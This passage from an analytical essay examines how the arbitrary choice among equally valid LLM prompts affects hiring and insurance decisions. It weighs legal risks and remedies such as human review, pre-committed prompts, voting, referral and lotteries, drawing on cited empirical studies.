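The general instruction to be fair is harder to assess because a model might respond by scoring women higher. The models in the Japanese study already did so, and a prompt that warned them about discrimination against women could have made the difference larger. An employer can check this by submitting the same applications under male and female names, with and without the instruction. If the instruction makes the name matter more, the employer should remove it. An employer that knew about the effect and kept the instruction would struggle to claim it hadn't intended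 the result. It probably couldn't blame the model either. The government failed when it tried to blame ChatGPT in the humanities grants case, though private firms face different rules.

Choosing between neutral prompts is different because the chosen prompt can treat every application the same way, whoever sent it. But the timing of the choice matters. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates did much better than Black ones. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment. An employer that discards results for this reason needs strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. The Court distinguished discarding results from designing a test beforehand to give everyone a fair opportunity.

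Suppose the employer with ten applicants has already used P3, sees that it selected only one person from group G, and switches to P2. A1 from group G gets a post and A2 from group H loses hers, although both are qualified. A2 can say, much as the firefighters did, that she lost it because of her group. If the employer had compared the prompts on last year's applications and adopted P2 before the ten applied, A2 would never have had a post to lose, and nobody would have known whom the choice would help.

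Even a search on past applications could become legally risky. The Office of Legal Counsel objects to disparate-impact rules partly because they push employers towards race-based decisions, and an employer that rejects a prompt for its racial effect has taken race into account in some sense. If the Supreme Court's decision in the Montgomery County case makes it easier to challenge neutral policies, opponents could use the records of a careful search as evidence against the organisation that carried it out.

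## Human review, voting, referral and lotteries as remedies

Even a thorough search for less discriminatory prompts will often leave several that are equally good, and Joan's result can depend on which one the insurer uses. The insurer could have a person read her application, commit to one prompt before anyone applies, take a vote across several prompts' results, refer disputed cases to a specialist, or draw lots. These remedies address different complaints, and some conflict with each other.

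### Human review

Joan might complain that nobody considered her application on its merits. If a manager reads her whole file and isn't swayed by the score, it no longer matters whether the model returned 64 or 67.

*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* reports the best test of whether people resist arbitrary scores in this way. In the 2021–22 admissions cycle, officers at a selective American university saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each application, based on the applicant's chance of admission as predicted from the university's past decisions. The researchers built two models by the same method, training one on the previous year's applications and the other on the previous two years'. The models were about equally accurate but gave different scores to 73.2% of the 19,545 applicants. The researchers randomly chose which model's score the officers saw for each applicant, and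 the officers didn't know which model had produced it.

| Applicants with different scores | Number | Admission rate, lower score shown | Admission rate, higher score shown | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 scored them higher | 7,166 | 4.2% | 4.5% | +0.29 (−0.65 to +1.23) |
| Model 2 scored them higher | 7,139 | 3.7% | 4.3% | +0.56 (−0.34 to +1.46) |
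| All | 14,305 | 4.0% | 4.4% | +0.42 (−0.23 to +1.07) |

Seeing the higher of the two scores made no detectable difference to admissions, and the effect didn't grow steadily as the gap between the scores widened. Applicants whom at least one model scored 9 or 10 had a better chance of getting in, but the estimated effect among them was slightly negative.

This is good evidence against a large effect, but a moderate one is still possible. An increase of 1.07 percentage points on an admission rate of 4.0% would raise an applicant's chances by about a quarter. The experiment also can't show whether the officers ignored the scores or used them while discounting small differences.

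The result may not carry over to Joan's case, because the university never used the score as a cut-off and its trained staff reviewed every application. The ICO found that managers may hardly look at low scorers, and even an independent-minded manager can't help an applicant whose file they don't read.

People can also follow a model's advice closely. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) studied biased hiring recommendations. According to the summary in *BiasLab* (2026), people who received recommendations from a racially biased AI chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time, while people without AI help chose candidates from different groups at equal rates. The 90% is a maximum, and the experiment tested a consistent racial preference rather than a choice between two equally good systems. The results are compatible with those from the university, where the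 score was not an admission recommendation and was one of many things that experienced staff considered.

An insurer could run the university's experiment on its own managers by scoring every application with two defensible prompts and randomly choosing which score to show. If managers accept about half of the applicants whose scores differ, roughly 1,500 such applicants would be enough to estimate the effect to within five percentage points. The managers would have to read applications on both sides of the cut-off. A simpler precaution is to have managers record their own decisions before seeing the score.

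### Fixing one prompt in advance

An applicant may suspect that a recruiter chose the prompt after seeing whom it would select, or changed it halfway through. The recruiter can prevent both by fixing the prompt, model version, settings and cut-off before applications open. Researchers take the same precaution. Vohra and Ravikiran fixed their prompts before collecting any data, and used the same wording for jobs, credit and medical care except for the verb that named the decision.

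The insurer also needs to be able to prove which prompt it used. It could leave a dated copy with an outside auditor, or publish a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from the prompt's text. The code doesn't reveal the prompt, but changing even a comma would produce a different code. If the prompt turns out to have a serious fault, the insurer should correct it and rerun every application, including those it has already scored.

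None of this explains why the insurer chose that prompt. The insurer could say that the prompt did best in testing, but *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* suggests treating that reason with caution. The researchers trained 50 versions of each of 20 medical image classifiers, varying only the random starting values of the last layer. In 19 of the 20 cases, they could not show that any version was less accurate than the best one. Versions that did well on one set of test images often did worse on another, and the version the researchers had used to tune the settings did not stand out from the rest.

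The researchers first compared only overall accuracy. A paired comparison, image by image, let them tell many more versions apart. For one type of model that read abdominal scans, only 12% of the other versions were statistically indistinguishable from the best on the final test images. The same kind of test might give the insurer a reason for its choice.

If several prompts remain, the insurer could draw one at random before applications open. Jain and colleagues note that Creel and Hellman suggest choosing randomly among equally good models. A random draw takes the choice away from the recruiter. If two of five prompts would select Joan, it gives her a 40% chance. But one draw settles the result for everybody with a similar CV. Drawing again for each round of hiring would at least stop the same people from losing every year.

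### Voting across prompts

Voting addresses the complaint that the result depended on an arbitrary choice of prompt. An insurer can choose an odd number of defensible prompts, run each application through all of them on the same model, and follow the majority. It can then tell a rejected applicant that most of the prompts it tried would have rejected her.

Running one prompt many times mainly reduces run-to-run variation, so it is not a substitute for voting across different prompts. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found diminishing returns from repeated votes and recommends starting with three to five.

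Voting across different prompts can make answers steadier. When GPT-4o mini labelled texts in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026), replacing a single prompt with a majority vote across five raised a measure of agreement from 0.71 to nearly 0.9. Steadier labels are not necessarily more correct, according to the study. The benefit also varies by task. In the study of financial complaints, averaging made decisions only slightly steadier.

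The choice of voters is itself open to multiplicity. Suppose the insurer has ten defensible prompts and randomly picks five of them to vote.

| Prompts (of ten) that select the applicant | Chance of selection by one random prompt | Chance of selection by a majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 50% |
| 6 | 60% | 74% |
| 7 | 70% | 92% |
| 8 or more | 80% or more | 100% |

Voting settles the clear cases, but an applicant whom six of the ten prompts select would still lose with about a quarter of the possible panels. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* makes the same point about small groups of models, which can disagree with each other about people near the cut-off. A larger panel reduces the problem, but it can't include prompts that nobody thought to write. If a recruiter who cares most about numeracy drafted seven of the ten prompts, the vote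 will mostly reflect that recruiter's preference.

For some choices, such as the order of its four criteria, the insurer doesn't have to pick voters because it can use every option, in this case all 24 orders. A method that needs fewer runs is to use four orders in which each criterion appears once in each position. Joan would then have little reason to complain that customer experience came last. The insurer can't use every option for wording, because there is no complete list of reasonable wordings.

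The insurer also has to decide how to combine the results. Suppose five prompts give Joan scores of 64, 64, 64, 67 and 70, and the cut-off is 65. She loses by three votes to two, but her average is 65.8, which is enough for an interview.

*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared several rules for combining ratings from different prompts by how well the results matched human ratings on three datasets. Averaging the ratings (correlations of 0.54 to 0.55) did better than taking the most common one (0.44 to 0.47). A rule that kept a rating only if more than half of the prompts produced it did best, at 0.55 to 0.63. But it left out every item without such a majority, and those were probably the hardest to rate. When the researchers used the average for those items, the result was worse than simple averaging on two of the three datasets. An employer can't leave out the applicants who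 are hardest to rate, so the majority rule's higher correlation is little reason to adopt it.

Voting can also make systemic exclusion worse. Suppose Joan would be accepted under 40% of all defensible prompts, and she applies to ten insurers. If each insurer uses one prompt drawn independently at random, the chance that all ten reject her is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. If each takes a majority vote of a very large number of prompts, each will be more consistent, but all ten will almost certainly reject her.

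### Referring disputed cases

A three-to-two vote among the prompts produces the same rejection letter as a five-to-nothing vote. Joan could object that the insurer should not let software settle a case when its own prompts give different answers. Under a referral rule, the insurer acts on the model's answer only when all the prompts give the same one, and otherwise sends the case to a person.

The medical imaging study tested this idea with groups of two, five and ten models. A group gave a diagnosis only if all its members agreed, and left the other images for an expert. The researchers checked how often two groups of the same size gave the same answer. In 18 of the 20 combinations of image type and model type, groups of ten were more consistent than single models, by up to 2.6 percentage points. These figures probably understate the benefit, because the researchers didn't count a diagnosis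 as stable when the second group abstained. In the other two combinations, both of which used breast ultrasounds, measured consistency fell by more than two percentage points.

Groups of models could still agree on a wrong answer. On chest X-rays in particular, all the models made some of the same errors, so referral would not have caught them. Likewise, an applicant whom every prompt wrongly rejects will never reach the specialist.

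The number of referrals depends heavily on the rule. If a hospital required all 50 versions of a classifier to agree, it would refer about 1% of images for the most consistent combination, which involved blood cells, and half for the least consistent, which involved breast ultrasounds. When an organisation requires unanimity, the share of cases it refers equals the ambiguity, so referrals rise as it adds prompts. In the earlier example of ten prompts, referring only applicants for whom at least two prompts gave a different result from the rest would cut referrals from 40% to under 9%.

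*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* applied 78 similarly accurate models to 1,881 people released from Catalan prisons in 2019. All the models gave the same result for nearly 70% of them, even though they gave quite different weights to the facts about each person. Most of the remaining cases were close to the cut-off between high and low risk. One possible reason for the agreement is that every model had to meet extra requirements, such as never raising a person's risk score because of progress in rehabilitation. An employer might similarly get fewer conflicting results by being stricter about which prompts it considers defensible.

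Referring the remaining 30%, which the study didn't test, would still mean reviewing more than 500 people. The study did test giving each person the lowest risk score from any model, which works like an appeal that succeeds automatically. This policy wrongly labelled 28% of the people who did not return to prison as likely reoffenders, compared with an average of 43% for single models trained without the study's fairness adjustments. But it missed 31% of those who did return, compared with 17% for the single models. The researchers defend this trade-off for punitive decisions, where the individual is harmed if their risk is overestimated.

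Referral works best when the expert can get information that prompting the model couldn't provide. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* weighs the cost of unnecessary referrals against the risk of missed errors, and assumes that the expert gets every referred case right. A loan officer can phone an applicant's employer or check whether the applicant has paid off a debt, but a manager who reads the same two CVs as the model may have no better basis for choosing between the candidates.

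Referral can also shift burdens between groups. Suppose a lender's prompts give conflicting results for 5% of applicants in one group and 15% in another. If each group has 1,000 applicants, 50 people in the first and 150 in the second must wait for a review and perhaps supply more documents. The second group bears more of the delay even if both end up with the same approval rate.

The reviewers may also treat the groups differently. The admissions study cites research on child welfare workers in Allegheny County. Under the algorithm alone, the gap between Black and white children in how often cases went forward was 20%, and the workers' judgement narrowed it to 9%. The admissions study also cites a study of Kentucky judges, who departed from recommended bail terms to impose harsher conditions more often on Black defendants than on comparable white defendants. Both studies concern people overriding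 an algorithm, not the referral of disputed cases, but they show that human discretion can narrow or widen a gap. An organisation that refers cases should record the referral rates, waiting times and outcomes for each group.

### Lotteries among disputed applicants

If a manager has read both files and still can't rank Joan and Hannah, the insurer could draw lots. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) argues that organisations should often do this when they use machine learning to share out scarce goods. The argument relies on Broome's account of why lotteries are fair.

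Jain, Creel and Wilson add a practical reason for lotteries. Organisations that always choose the same kinds of people can't learn how others would have done. An insurer that never hires people like Joan won't find out whether they handle claims well. With a lottery, it would hire some of them, and their performance could eventually show which of the insurer's prompts is better.

One version of the proposal uses several equally good models to find the people whose predictions vary most, and randomises the decisions about them. Another is a partial lottery near the cut-off. With 100 places, for example, the 75 highest-ranked applicants get one automatically, and the next 50 enter a draw for the remaining 25, with better odds for those ranked higher.

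In *Allocation Multiplicity*, Jain and colleagues tested this partial lottery on data modelled on real hospital patients. A hospital had to choose patients for a care programme, and a patient counted as qualified if they would have at least a certain number of chronic illnesses the following year. They compared the lottery with selection by equally good models, and also tried a larger lottery for half of the places.

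| Patients selected | Patients qualified | Selected patients who were qualified: models | Smaller lottery | Larger lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 32% | 87.6% | 86.9% | 83.4% |
| 25% | 55% | 95.2% | 95.2% | 94.3% |
| 50% | 32% | 60.4% | 59.9% | 59.3% |
| 50% | 55% | 90.4% | 88.5% | 85.0% |

Jain and colleagues put the loss from the smaller lottery at only around 1%. That is fair for most rows, but in the last row the loss was about two percentage points, and the larger lottery's was more than five. An organisation should therefore limit the draw to people it can't separate on the evidence it has.

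They also argue that a lottery may lower the quality of selections only slightly, because so many selections are equally good. For example, there are more than three million ways to choose ten people from 25 qualified applicants. But the organisation doesn't know which 25 are qualified, so this number doesn't show that a random draw will find good people. The test results are better evidence of how well a lottery would select.

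A lottery restricted to patients on whom the models disagreed would have missed many qualified patients. When the hospital selected 25% of patients and 32% were qualified, about 10% to 30% of the qualified patients were rejected by every model, depending on how the researchers produced the models. All the models also gave Black patients lower predictions than equally sick white patients. Voting and referral would not have helped patients rejected by every model. A partial lottery near the cut-off could reach some of them, because entry depends on a patient's rank rather than on disagreement between models. The others would need better data or a different way of assessing who is qualified.

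Lotteries also have a boundary. If Joan's 64 puts her just outside the group that enters the draw, the order of the criteria has still reduced her chances, but by less than if she had missed an ordinary cut-off. In the partial lottery for 100 places, the 50 people in the draw have on average an even chance, so by missing it she loses at most about a 50% chance of a place, rather than a certain place. If the odds fall gradually towards zero at the bottom of the group, she loses even less.

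A more serious objection is that the applicants in the draw may not be equally qualified, so a lottery may reject the better one. The insurer should therefore look for more evidence first, for example by giving Joan and Hannah a short test of claims handling. If it can't get more evidence at a reasonable cost, choosing by an accidental feature of its prompt may also reject the better applicant, and it gives one of them no chance.

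The public may also resist lotteries. The recidivism study cites research that found people often view randomisation unfavourably. They may accept it more readily if the organisation announces the draw in advance, explains who enters it and lets an outsider watch.

Unlike voting, separate lotteries make it unlikely that every employer will reject the same person. If Joan had a 50% chance in each of ten independent draws, she would lose all ten about 0.1% of the time. If the number of interviews is fixed, though, any interview she gains would still leave one fewer for the other applicants.

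Lotteries suit scarce goods that nobody is strictly owed. A lender that can afford to approve every borderline borrower doesn't need to draw lots, and a public agency should not use a lottery to decide who qualifies for a disability benefit. If the agency's prompts produce different answers about a claimant, somebody has to find out whether she meets the criteria.
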